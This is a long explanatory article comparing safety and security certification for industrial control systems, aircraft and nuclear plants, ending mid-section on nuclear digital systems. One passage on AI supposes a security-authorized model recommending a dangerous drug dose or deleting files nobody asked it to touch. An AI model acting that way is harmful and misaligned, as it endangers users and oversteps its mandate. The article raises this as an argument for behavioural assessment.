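# Separate safety and security certification in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, and what it suggests for authorizing AI

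## What is the difference between certifying safety and certifying security?

In safety certification, an official or accredited body confirms that a product or installation will not cause unacceptable harm when something in it goes wrong. Security certification confirms the same for cases where someone deliberately interferes with it. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet both kinds of requirement, and over several decades engineers and regulators have built a separate body of practice for each, with its own vocabulary, methods and specialists. The requirements, evidence and approval for each purpose form a track, and how separate the two tracks are varies by field. This separation now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because governments that approve AI systems for their own use do so mainly on security grounds.

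### Hazard and threat

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable harm that a system's failures, errors or unintended behaviour might cause, assuming nobody is attacking it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical equipment, uses the term more narrowly, for the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2004). A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety in this sense, but heat-resistant insulation on the same motor does not, although it guards against the same danger.

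Security is the protection of a system, its data or its materials against people who act deliberately and without authority.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a cracked pipe, a stuck relay or an error in a program. A threat is a person or group that could deliberately cause harm or loss, or the act itself. A threat can produce a hazard, since a saboteur who opens a valve leaves the plant in the same state as a fault that opens it. Menon and Vidalis, who study conflicts between the two disciplines, trace their different assessment techniques and criteria for accepting risk to safety's focus on hazards and security's focus on threats. Some of the vocabulary is still unsettled. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first tried to harmonize the terms of nuclear safety and nuclear security only in 2022, and issued the resulting glossary as an interim edition.

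### One valve, analysed for failure and for attack

A chemical reactor, for example, may hold materials that give off heat as they react. A controller reads a temperature sensor and, when the temperature passes a set limit, shuts a motorized valve on the feed pipe, so that the reaction runs out of material and cools.

A safety engineer starts from the hazard, overheating while the feed is open, and looks for everything that could keep the valve from closing. The sensor may drift, the software may contain an error, the motor may burn out or the valve may seize. The engineer then estimates the worst outcome, such as a burst vessel and several deaths, and how often the plant relies on the valve. If experience shows that the temperature reaches the limit once a year, and the regulator will tolerate at most one burst in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on at most one demand in 5,000. IEC splits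 the result into a safety function requirement (close the valve within so many seconds of the limit) and a safety integrity requirement (how reliably it must do so). The evidence comes from failure records for that model of motor, regular test closures and software reviews. Two valves on the same pipe that failed independently would both fail on only one demand in 25 million, though shared causes such as a power cut make the real gain smaller.

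A security analyst starts from people: a dismissed technician whose password still works, a criminal group that wants a ransom, a hostile state. The analyst traces the routes by which each could reach the controller, such as the port for maintenance laptops, a link to the company's business network or a software update from the supplier. Ladkin (2017), in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, uses a reactor of this kind to describe three things an intruder can do:

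- Create the hazard, for example by letting in more reactant than the process can bear.
- Raise its frequency. If the temperature reaches the limit every day instead of once a year, a valve that fails once in 5,000 demands will fail about once in 14 years, although nothing about the valve has changed.
- Disable the protection, by blocking the sensor signal or altering the program. The figure of one in 5,000 then describes nothing. The second valve adds little if both run the same software, because one altered program holds both open.

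An intruder can do all of this in a single night of their choosing. The safety engineer made no mistake, but the figures were valid only while nobody was trying to defeat the valve.

In a companion chapter, *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin (2017) concludes that engineers should not assign a probability to such an attack. He instead grades a weakness by the barriers to an attack that remain. At level 1, nobody knows of the weakness. At level 2, someone knows of it but has no exploit, or working method of using it. At level 3, an exploit exists. At level 4, there is also a way of getting it into the particular system, and at level 5 it is already inside and only has to run. (An attack that merely abuses services the system offers to the outside needs no installation, so level 3 is the highest level for such attacks.) Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the hazard to measure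 what is possible rather than what is probable. A weakness in the valve's controller can rise from level 2 to level 3 because a stranger publishes a few lines of code, so a security approval can go out of date even though the product has not changed.

### The limits of probability against an adversary

Safety analysts conventionally measure risk by combining the severity of an outcome with its probability, in the simplest case by multiplying them. Terrorism analysts have adapted this method by multiplying three factors: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rejected the multiplication because the three factors depend on one another. An intelligent attacker looks for targets where vulnerability and consequence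 are high, so strengthening one target changes the probability of attack on the others. Analysts overstate the benefit of a defence if they ignore this effect, and understate it if they ignore deterrence. Past frequencies are also of little help in estimating the probability of attack, because serious attacks are rare and attackers change their methods in response to defences.

Better estimates do not necessarily solve the problem. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) work through a case in which both sides agree on every starting probability. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and a successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can either cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or cut the deaths from both to 200,000. On the conventional analysis, the attacker will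 choose B. Defending B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives (60% of 900,000) and defending both plans saves 480,000 (60% of 800,000), so the defender should defend only B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it, and otherwise the attacker turns to A. Defending B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but the split defence now saves 576,000, because it also covers the cases in which A is tried and succeeds. The better choice has changed only because the attacker knows more when choosing. Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who sees the defender's ranking of five attacks by likelihood and always picks the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

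Some researchers have still tried to measure security numerically. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed treating security breaches as engineers treat failures, but measuring the attacker's effort instead of time. Hours of operation are a poor measure because a system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a deliberate breach, whereas engineers assume that a machine in use can always fail. Mean effort to the next breach, counted in money, skill and time, would be better. The group called its proposal tentative. Effort is hard to define, since a bribe takes effect in an instant and its chance of success depends on its size. Even with a good measure of effort, a plant owner would need to know how much effort attackers will spend in order to estimate the risk per year.

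When the National Research Council published its report, specialists still disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to attacks. Some accepted probabilities if the attack scenario was narrow enough. Others wanted game-theory models, which nobody had yet developed for problems of realistic complexity.

Safety figures also have a weakness when applied to software. Failure records describe hardware that wears out, whereas a mistake in a specification or program is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right inputs arrive. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of IEC's general safety standard, acknowledges that the probability of such failures cannot, in general, be quantified. It lets a developer claim the target figure by meeting all the standard's requirements. For software, then, much of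 the evidence in both safety and security certification concerns how carefully people built and checked the system. The remaining difference is that security certification must account for an attacker who searches for the inputs that trigger an error.

### Certification, licensing and authorization

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organization meets stated requirements. It often applies to a design, so one certificate covers many copies. The certifier may be a state authority, as for aircraft, or a private body. IEC writes standards and leaves certification to others. It describes an international scheme under which manufacturers of industrial control equipment can obtain certificates of conformity to its security standards.

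A licence is a state authority's permission for a named holder to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor. It comes with conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it.

A security authorization is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it operate. The US government calls this an authority to operate (ATO), and the person who grants or refuses it is the authorizing official. That official normally works for the organization that will use the system and, unlike a certifier, is accountable for the risk.

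People often use "certification", "licensing" and "authorization" interchangeably, but one installation may need all three. For example, a private laboratory could certify the valve's controller, the state could license the plant, and an official could authorize the government computer system that receives the controller's readings.

### Assurance levels

An assurance level sets how much evidence a developer must supply, based on how bad a failure or an attack would be. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The required level rises with the severity of the injury and with how often people face the hazard. Each step up cuts the permitted probability of a dangerous failure by a factor of ten and calls for stricter engineering. A valve that fails once in 5,000 demands, for example, falls in level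 3.

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, also has four levels, which IEC matches to the strength of the attacker. The table compares the two sets of levels. The failure rates come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, and the descriptions of attackers come from *IEC 62443 Standard*, a documentation page by Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment.

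| Level | IEC 61508: permitted dangerous failures | IEC 62443: whom the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | People who make mistakes, without hostile intent |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | A lone hacker with general skills and simple means |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A group with knowledge of control systems and moderate resources |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | A state with extended resources and high motivation |

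The two scales use the same numbers but measure different things. A valve rated at safety level 3 may have no defence against even a lone hacker. Security is also hard to reduce to a single grade. Under IEC 62443, a system receives a separate level for each of seven properties, and IEC gives the example of a zone that needs level 3 for identifying its users but only level 1 for keeping data confidential.

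PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a page for practitioners, objects that levels based on the attacker are hard to compare with a company's other risks, and reports that many corporations grade by consequence instead. Civil aviation also grades software safety by consequence, basing the level on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven levels that grade how deeply an evaluator examines the product. None of the security scales measures how often attackers will get in. Littlewood and colleagues made that point about an older American scheme, in which a higher level reflected more safeguards in development but did not guarantee fewer breaches in use.

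### Four things that can be separate

When people call safety and security certification "separate", they may mean any of four things:

- the analysis, which is the search for what could go wrong, starting from failures or from people;
- the standard, which is the document that sets the requirements;
- the approval decision, which is the act of granting or refusing, once for both matters or once for each;
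- the deciding authority, which is the body or official that takes the decision.

A field can separate some parts of safety and security certification and keep others together. Two teams may analyse a system under different standards and give their results to one official, who makes a single decision. One authority may also issue two approvals through two offices. In US civil aviation and US medical device approval, a single authority in each field decides on both safety and cybersecurity, however separate the methods and documents are.

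Industrial control has separate standards for safety and security, linked at the hazard analysis stage. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the safety standard, requires analysts to consider malevolent action when they identify hazards. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis, for which the standard refers them to IEC 62443. Ladkin reviewed the clauses and found no specific measure that a developer must take to secure the system. The third edition, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, keeps this arrangement, with binding requirements on malevolent action only at the hazard and risk analysis stage (IEC, 2026). IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) gives separate guidance on using the two standards together.

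This division can leave a gap between safety and security certification. The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes a specification for safety functions in industrial equipment. It leaves security out of the compliance tests because it assumes the underlying mechanisms already provide it. Whoever assembles the final application must do the threat analysis, so a product can pass its safety tests before anyone has checked that assumption for the plant where it will run.

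### Why the question arises for AI

The official who authorizes an AI system on security grounds mainly judges whether it is adequately protected: who can log in, who can alter the model, and where the data goes. A model can meet every such requirement and still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug or delete files that nobody asked it to touch, without any intruder being involved. Evidence of safety would have to come from behavioural assessment, which means testing and judging how an AI model acts, including harmful or unintended acts that no attacker caused.

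## How does aviation certify software safety and cybersecurity?

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which an aviation authority issues once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. A company that later makes a major change to the design, such as adding an internet connection, needs a supplemental type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Each authority decides on both safety and cybersecurity in a single certification project and issues no separate security certificate, but safety and cybersecurity have separate analyses and standards.

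### Failure conditions and probability targets

The main safety rule for equipment on transport category airplanes, which include airliners and larger business jets, is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, the worse an outcome would be, the rarer it must be. The FAA's 1988 circular *AC 25.1309-1A*, since replaced, called this a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity.

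Applicants apply the principle to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of every cockpit display, regardless of which faults caused it. For each aircraft function, analysts ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly, and whether the crew would notice. They classify the result as catastrophic (many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft), hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. Then they identify the component faults that could cause it, alone or in combination, and calculate how often it would happen.

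Under the rule, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. Guidance defines "extremely improbable" as about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. That figure comes from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, with about a tenth of these due to faults in aircraft systems. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults in 10 million hours. Engineers then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

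A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours, so applicants have to show compliance mainly by analysis. The FAA's current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable means of compliance but allows others.

### Software levels A to E

Because failure rates do not capture programming errors, aviation grades how carefully software is developed. The standard is DO-178C, published by RTCA, a US non-profit in which industry and regulators write aviation standards together. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. A program's software level depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to.

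| Worst failure condition | Permitted frequency, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D | 26 | 2 | None |
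| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, for example that a test exists for every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C, because from level C upward the developer must also verify the detailed design and the source code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of them need an independent check, and the tests must exercise the program's logic more thoroughly.

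Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose an aircraft computer may accept new software only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the crew have set a switch or a mechanic has inserted a maintenance key. The three upper levels call for different amounts of testing:

- At level C, one test in which the computer accepts the software may be enough, because it runs every line.
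- At level B, the decision must come out both ways. The tester could set the switch on the ground, where the computer should accept, and again in flight, where it should refuse.
- At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes two more tests on the ground: one with neither switch nor key, and one with the key alone.

If the programmer has read the key signal backwards, so that a missing key counts as present, both level B tests still give the right answer. The level A test with neither switch nor key exposes the mistake, because the computer accepts software it should refuse. Level A testing here uses four of the eight possible combinations.

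Unlike IEC 61508, DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its levels. Aviation analysts normally leave software errors out of their failure probability calculations and rely on the level. Designers can also lower the required level by splitting a function. Under ARP4754, guidance on aircraft development from the engineering society SAE International, two level B programs may replace one level A program if they are independent enough that a single mistake will not make both fail. Like the reactor's second valve, the second program adds little protection against an intruder who can alter both programs.

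### Where the safety analysis stops

The software-loading logic would pass all four tests even on an aircraft whose maintenance key any visitor could copy. The safety rules deliberately exclude this problem. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), which proposed revisions to section 25.1309, defined the "events" that analysts must consider as occurrences that originate apart from the airplane itself, such as gusts, lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires. It added that the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts."

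Designers cannot control lightning, birds or saboteurs, but engineers can estimate how often lightning and birds strike. The same document classifies an incorrect action by maintenance staff as an error, which analysts do have to consider. The safety analysis therefore covers a mechanic who loads the wrong software by accident, but not one who does it on purpose.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), published on 27 August 2024, adopted the revised safety rule. Six days earlier, the FAA had proposed a separate rule on cybersecurity.

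### Intentional unauthorized electronic interaction

The cybersecurity proposal, the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), covers intentional unauthorized electronic interaction. This means human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorized access to its information or system interfaces, or through their unauthorized use, disruption, modification or destruction. The term includes malware and the effects of external systems. The routes that concern the FAA include loadable software, maintenance laptops, network links at airport gates, USB devices, satellite communications and the tablets pilots bring aboard.

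Physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming fall outside the term. The FAA leaves wire cutting and fuel contamination to other federal agencies, and cockpit doors come under a separate design rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) as threats to US airspace but had not finished assessing the risk. That finding concerns the airspace as a whole, but certification has a gap too, because an aircraft can meet every requirement on electronic interaction even if no one has shown that it can withstand jamming.

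RTCA and EUROCAE have written standards for the security track, parallel to DO-178C. DO-326A, which RTCA has since revised as DO-326B, sets out what the applicant must analyse, in what order, and what to show the authority. DO-356A supplies the methods. DO-355 covers the aircraft's working life, including how an operator should control software loading, ground equipment, network access points and digital certificates.

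Security analysts assess threat conditions, the counterpart of failure conditions in safety analysis. A threat condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants to which an attack has contributed. Analysts class both kinds of condition on the same severity scale, from catastrophic to no effect, but judge their likelihood differently. The FAA expects an applicant to assess how likely an attacker is to exploit each weakness. DO-356A provides for ranking that likelihood instead of expressing it as a rate per flight hour, so security has no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion safety target.

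DO-356A also assigns security assurance levels to protective measures, from 0, which requires no security-specific assurance, to 3, for measures that guard against the most severe effects. Part of the evidence comes from what the standard calls refutation, in which engineers try to defeat the protection, for example with penetration tests or large volumes of malformed input. DO-178C has no close parallel. Its testers also try abnormal inputs, but they start from the requirements and check that the program meets them, while engineers doing refutation look for anything the requirements failed to rule out.

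### The limit on scope

The American and European texts both cover an attack only if it could harm the safety of the aircraft. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* gives the example of a device that processes passengers' credit cards. Airlines and manufacturers may have good reason to protect it, but EASA treats that protection as part of their business practice and does not review it for certification. The FAA takes the same view unless the device could also affect systems that matter for safety, in which case the rule covers it.

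The proviso makes the network around the card reader as important as the device. A reader on an isolated cabin network is outside the authority's concern, even if it leaks card numbers. If the reader shares a network with equipment that can reach the flight systems, it becomes a possible route of attack, and the applicant must deal with it. The authority's concern is limited in this way because the law gives the FAA power to set standards for safe flight. Aviation security certification is therefore narrower than its name suggests, and covers confidentiality, for instance, only where losing it could endanger the aircraft.

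### From the Boeing 787 to a proposed general rule

Older aircraft had little need for cybersecurity certification because outsiders had almost no electronic path to their critical systems, and the FAA wrote its rules on that assumption. The Boeing 787's networks were much more connected, so the agency began to fill the gap with special conditions, which are rules it issues for a single design when a novel feature falls outside its existing standards.

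The FAA has since issued cybersecurity conditions for every new transport category design and every relevant modification, 68 of them between 2013 and 2022. Their content has changed little. Before Honeywell could connect the previously isolated systems of the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) required three things of it:

- It must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorized access from outside, including access that maintenance work makes possible.
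- It must identify and assess the security threats, and put effective protection in place against all harm to safety, functionality and continued airworthiness.
- It must give the operator procedures for keeping the protection intact, including after later modifications.

Honeywell applied in March 2025, and the conditions took effect on 1 June 2026. They bind only Honeywell. The FAA issued them without prior public comment because it had already published substantially the same conditions several times and received no substantive comments. The conditions are short. They state what the applicant must achieve and leave the technical detail to the means of compliance, which are the methods the applicant agrees on with the FAA. In the early projects, the FAA set out its position in an "issue paper" for each project, and the applicant wrote a matching certification plan. Once RTCA had published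 its security standards, manufacturers asked to use those standards instead.

Replacing this routine with a general rule has taken a long time. An advisory committee began work in December 2014, and its working group of industry and government experts delivered unanimous recommendations in August 2016. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider revising its rules. The FAA proposed a rule on 21 August 2024. It would add a section 25.1319 requiring applicants to identify and assess the risks from all intentional unauthorized electronic interactions, mitigate them as necessary, and provide instructions for maintaining the protection. Matching requirements would apply to engines and propellers.

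The FAA expected the rule to change little in substance. Its own savings would be modest, at 170 hours of staff time and $13,498 for each special condition it no longer had to write, or about $92,000 a year. The agency had no figures for manufacturers' savings and asked them for data. The stronger argument for the rule was consistency, because conditions written project by project could come to differ from one another and from foreign rules.

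The rule was still a proposal in mid-2026. On 1 June, Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews rules for the White House. In July, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated on 24 November 2026, does not list it among the final rules published since mid-September. By comparison, the revision of the safety rule went from proposal to final text in about 20 months.

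The proposal would also separate the safety and security tracks more clearly. According to the FAA, past special conditions generally required designs to prevent both "inadvertent" and "malicious" changes, so the security track covered some honest mistakes. The agency mentions only malicious changes when it explains how an applicant would satisfy section 25.1319. Inadvertent changes would then fall mainly under the safety analysis, which already covers errors by crew and maintenance staff.

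### The European rules for aircraft and organizations

EASA also began with special conditions, but it turned the working group's recommendations into general specifications in July 2020. Its rule for large aircraft is CS 25.1319, from which the American proposal took its number. The rule requires that systems, "considered separately and in relation to other systems", be protected against intentional unauthorized electronic interactions that may harm the aircraft's safety. The applicant complies by showing that it has identified, assessed and mitigated the security risks "as necessary".

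The two authorities explain those last words differently. EASA takes them to mean that the applicant may choose suitable means of mitigation. The FAA stresses that its Administrator would decide whether the applicant had done enough. This difference may be small in practice, because EASA must also be satisfied before it issues a certificate. The rules differ more in which aircraft they cover. EASA has adopted similar provisions for small aircraft and rotorcraft, while the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for them.

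EASA also regulates organizations, through requirements known as Part-IS. An organization under Part-IS must run a management system for information security risks that could affect aviation safety. It must assess and treat those risks, and detect and report incidents. The requirements are in two regulations. One has applied since 16 October 2025, mainly to companies that design and build aircraft and to airports. The other has applied since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and the authorities themselves.

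CS 25.1319 covers the design of the aircraft, whereas Part-IS covers, for instance, the office network of the company that writes the aircraft's software. An intruder in that network could alter a program before anyone loads it onto the aircraft, and the aircraft's own protections might not reveal the change. The two sets of rules can also overlap. EASA's 22 questions and answers to help organizations prepare for Part-IS include a separate category on how it relates to certified products.

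### A wireless gateway on both tracks

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2022) dealt with a typical modification. L2 Consulting Services, a company that modifies aircraft, wanted to install a network on two models of Bombardier business jet. The network would connect previously isolated systems to satellite services, the operator's networks and pilots' tablets. The FAA wrote one set of conditions for access from outside the aircraft and another for access from inside. In the following invented example, a gateway of the same general kind receives the planned route from the operator's office by satellite and passes it to the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along it.

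On the safety track, the analysts ask what the gateway's faults could do. If it stops working, the pilots type in the route by hand, which is a minor failure condition. If it garbles the route and nobody notices, the aircraft could fly towards high ground, which the analysts class as hazardous. The office therefore adds a checksum to each route, a number calculated from the message, and the flight management computer repeats the calculation before accepting the route. If the gateway garbled a message once in 10,000 flight hours and the checksum missed one garbled message in 65,536, an undetected error would occur about once in 655 million hours, well inside the limit of one in 10 million. Because the flight management computer catches the errors, the gateway's own software may need only level D, which has 26 objectives and doesn't require structural coverage.

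On the security track, the analysts consider a passenger on the cabin wireless network, an intruder using the satellite link, and a mechanic with an infected laptop. The checksum stops none of them, because its formula isn't secret and an attacker who changes the route can calculate a new checksum to match.

An attacker could also go beyond route messages. If the gateway connects to the port through which mechanics load software, an intruder could try to replace the program in the flight management computer. This is why both rules require applicants to consider systems "in relation to other systems". Applicants have to consider the severity of the worst effect an attacker could cause through the gateway, which could be catastrophic. The measures that protect the gateway could then need security assurance level 3, although its software needs only level D for safety.

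The applicant responds with different defences. The office signs each route with a secret key, so an altered message no longer matches its signature. A filter passes only the few message types the gateway needs. A hard-wired switch disconnects the loading port whenever the aircraft is in the air. The evidence consists of the risk assessment, network drawings, tests of each defence and the results of attempts to break in.

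The safety and security evidence both go to the FAA. As GAO describes the process, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and the applicant's security risk assessment, and the applicant must reduce the risks to the FAA's satisfaction. The applicant then tests the protections on a prototype with all its systems in place, using FAA-approved test plans. At the end the FAA makes one decision about the modification, and it cannot approve the gateway as safe and leave its security for another agency to settle later.

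GAO found that this process, together with the proposed rule, matched all the key practices it had drawn from federal and industry guidance. It also knew of no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the aircraft's electronic systems. Neither point is strong evidence that the protections would hold, because GAO compared documented procedures with recommended ones, and the lack of reported attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

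The FAA issues its own security authorizations for the ground computers it runs for air traffic control, using the government's usual risk management framework, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must convince an outside authority. The agency uses both certification and security authorization, depending on who owns the system.

### Security after the certificate

Security evidence can go out of date even if the design does not change, so the operator takes on part of the security work. The FAA's *AC 119-1A* describes the aircraft network security program that airlines and certain other operators need for aircraft with such special conditions. The FAA must authorize the program, which covers who may connect to the aircraft's networks, how the operator controls software changes, and how staff detect and respond to incidents.

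Manufacturers and authorities also find weaknesses in aircraft already in service. On 17 February 2026 the FAA published *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), which covers the same two models that L2 had applied to modify. The directive concerns Bombardier's equipment and does not mention L2's network. The locking features on certain network ports had "discrepancies" that could allow unapproved access. Owners must install locks within six months, at an estimated cost of $887 per aircraft for one hour of labour and $802 in parts. The total for the 1,313 affected aircraft on the US register is about $1.16 million.

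The FAA ordinarily uses airworthiness directives to order repairs of safety defects, such as a cracked fitting, and it required the port locks in the same way. Transport Canada, the authority in the country of design, issued its own directive in January 2025 and notified the FAA, which found an "unsafe condition" and made the repair compulsory in the United States. The FAA based its finding on the possibility that an unauthorized person might be able to connect. It gave no probability for an intrusion and reported no case of one.

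The FAA did handle information differently than it would for a typical mechanical defect. It sent the directive to known owners and operators on 10 July 2025 but did not publish it until seven months later. It argued that inviting public comment before operators had complied "would be detrimental to transportation security". Publicity could help an intruder identify which aircraft have unlocked ports, whereas it does not make a cracked fitting more likely to break.

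US owners did not have to act until three years after Bombardier issued service bulletins with a remedy in July 2022, which was slow for a weakness that the FAA considered too urgent for public comment. The directive gives credit to owners who had already followed the bulletins.

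## How does nuclear regulation treat reactor safety and plant security?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. Before it grants a licence, it must find that the plant will not put the public at undue risk or harm the country's "common defense and security", in the words of the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC uses different rules and methods for the safety and security findings. The safety requirements are mainly in Parts 50 and 52 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under Part 50, a company obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence, while Part 52 allows a single combined licence. The security requirements for plants licensed under either part are in Part 73.

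### Design basis accidents

A design basis accident is one that engineers must show the plant would withstand, however unlikely it is. In the best-known example, the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor breaks completely. Analysts also assume that the plant has lost power from the grid and that the most damaging single fault has disabled part of the emergency equipment. The remaining pumps must still cool the fuel. For the common types of reactor, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in the calculation, and no more than 17% of the tube wall may oxidize.

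The applicant also calculates the radiation dose outside the plant for an accident in which much of the fuel melts but the containment building leaks only slightly. In that accident, a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the company controls, may receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours, roughly 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

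A plant passes if calculations using NRC-accepted methods show that it stays within the limits for every accident on the list. Passing does not require an estimate of how often a pipe will break.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Serious accidents can also result from several smaller faults. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Analysts look for such sequences with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the possible successes and failures of equipment and crew, and estimate how often each path would damage the reactor core.

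Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, both emergency generators then fail to start one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in ten. This sequence of failures would damage the core about once in 300,000 years. NRC staff compare the total frequency of core damage from all such sequences with a benchmark of once in 10,000 years, so this one would account for about 3% of the benchmark.

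Applicants for a combined licence must submit the results of a probabilistic risk assessment, but the NRC licensed most of today's plants before it required one. The results help the agency judge proposed changes and decide what to inspect, but they do not replace the limits for design basis accidents. They also do not cover deliberate attacks. When the Commission set its safety goals in 1986, it excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring that risk.

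### The design basis threat

For security, the NRC defines a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The public version, in section 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. It also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattack. The NRC withholds the number of attackers and the details of their equipment from the public as Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified but protected information. In April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued an order that made the design basis threat more severe.

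A design basis threat works much like a design basis accident. The regulator defines the threat in advance and the licensee must show that the plant can withstand it, so nobody has to estimate the probability of an attack, which specialists have found hard to do. However, this proves the plant's defences only up to the chosen limit. Section 50.13 also relieves licensees of any duty to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, which the government regards as its own responsibility. Licensees therefore have little duty to defend against the state attacker at the top of the IEC 62443 scale.

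### Security plans and mock attacks

A company sets out its defences in four plans, which cover physical security, guard training, the response to an attack, and cybersecurity. According to the NRC's *Standard Format and Content of Physical Security Plans, Training and Qualification Plans* (2018), a draft guide, staff review everything from barriers and alarms to the chain of command and equipment maintenance. Outsiders cannot check much of this work because the NRC withholds the sensitive parts of the plans and its own guides on applying the design basis threat and identifying targets.

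Security plans centre on target sets, which are combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would lead to core or spent fuel damage. For instance, if either of two pumps can cool the reactor, an attacker has to disable both, so they belong to the same set. Engineers need the safety analysis to identify target sets, so the security track depends on the safety track from the start.

The NRC then tests the defences in force-on-force exercises, which the Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires at each plant at least once every three years. A mock adversary team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" a complete target set while the plant's guards try to stop it. The guards succeed if at least part of every target set survives. If the exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant must correct it or put a substitute measure in place. The guards know roughly when the exercise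 will take place, because the plant needs a second force on duty to protect it during the exercise. A success shows that the defences can work against an attack of the chosen size, but it doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with the one-in-10,000 benchmark for accidents.

The NRC regulates some deliberate acts outside Part 73. When the NRC (2009) rewrote its security rules, it put the requirements for responding to an aircraft attack in Part 50 because they concerned the whole plant, not only the guard force. A separate Part 50 rule required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash. In 2026 the NRC decided to end that requirement on a conditional basis, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

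### How the NRC divided digital systems

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. If the system runs on software, either a programming mistake or an intruder could stop it from working. The NRC now reviews the two dangers separately, but for several years it treated them together.

Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff accept, and companies may propose others. Regulatory Guide 1.152, on computers in safety systems, began in 1985 as guidance on software quality. When the NRC revised it in January 2006, the agency had imposed some cybersecurity measures by order but had no general regulation on the subject, so it put detailed security guidance into this safety guide. Applicants who followed it looked for weaknesses at every stage of a system's life and checked the code for back doors, viruses and other malicious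 content, so safety reviewers had to consider attackers.

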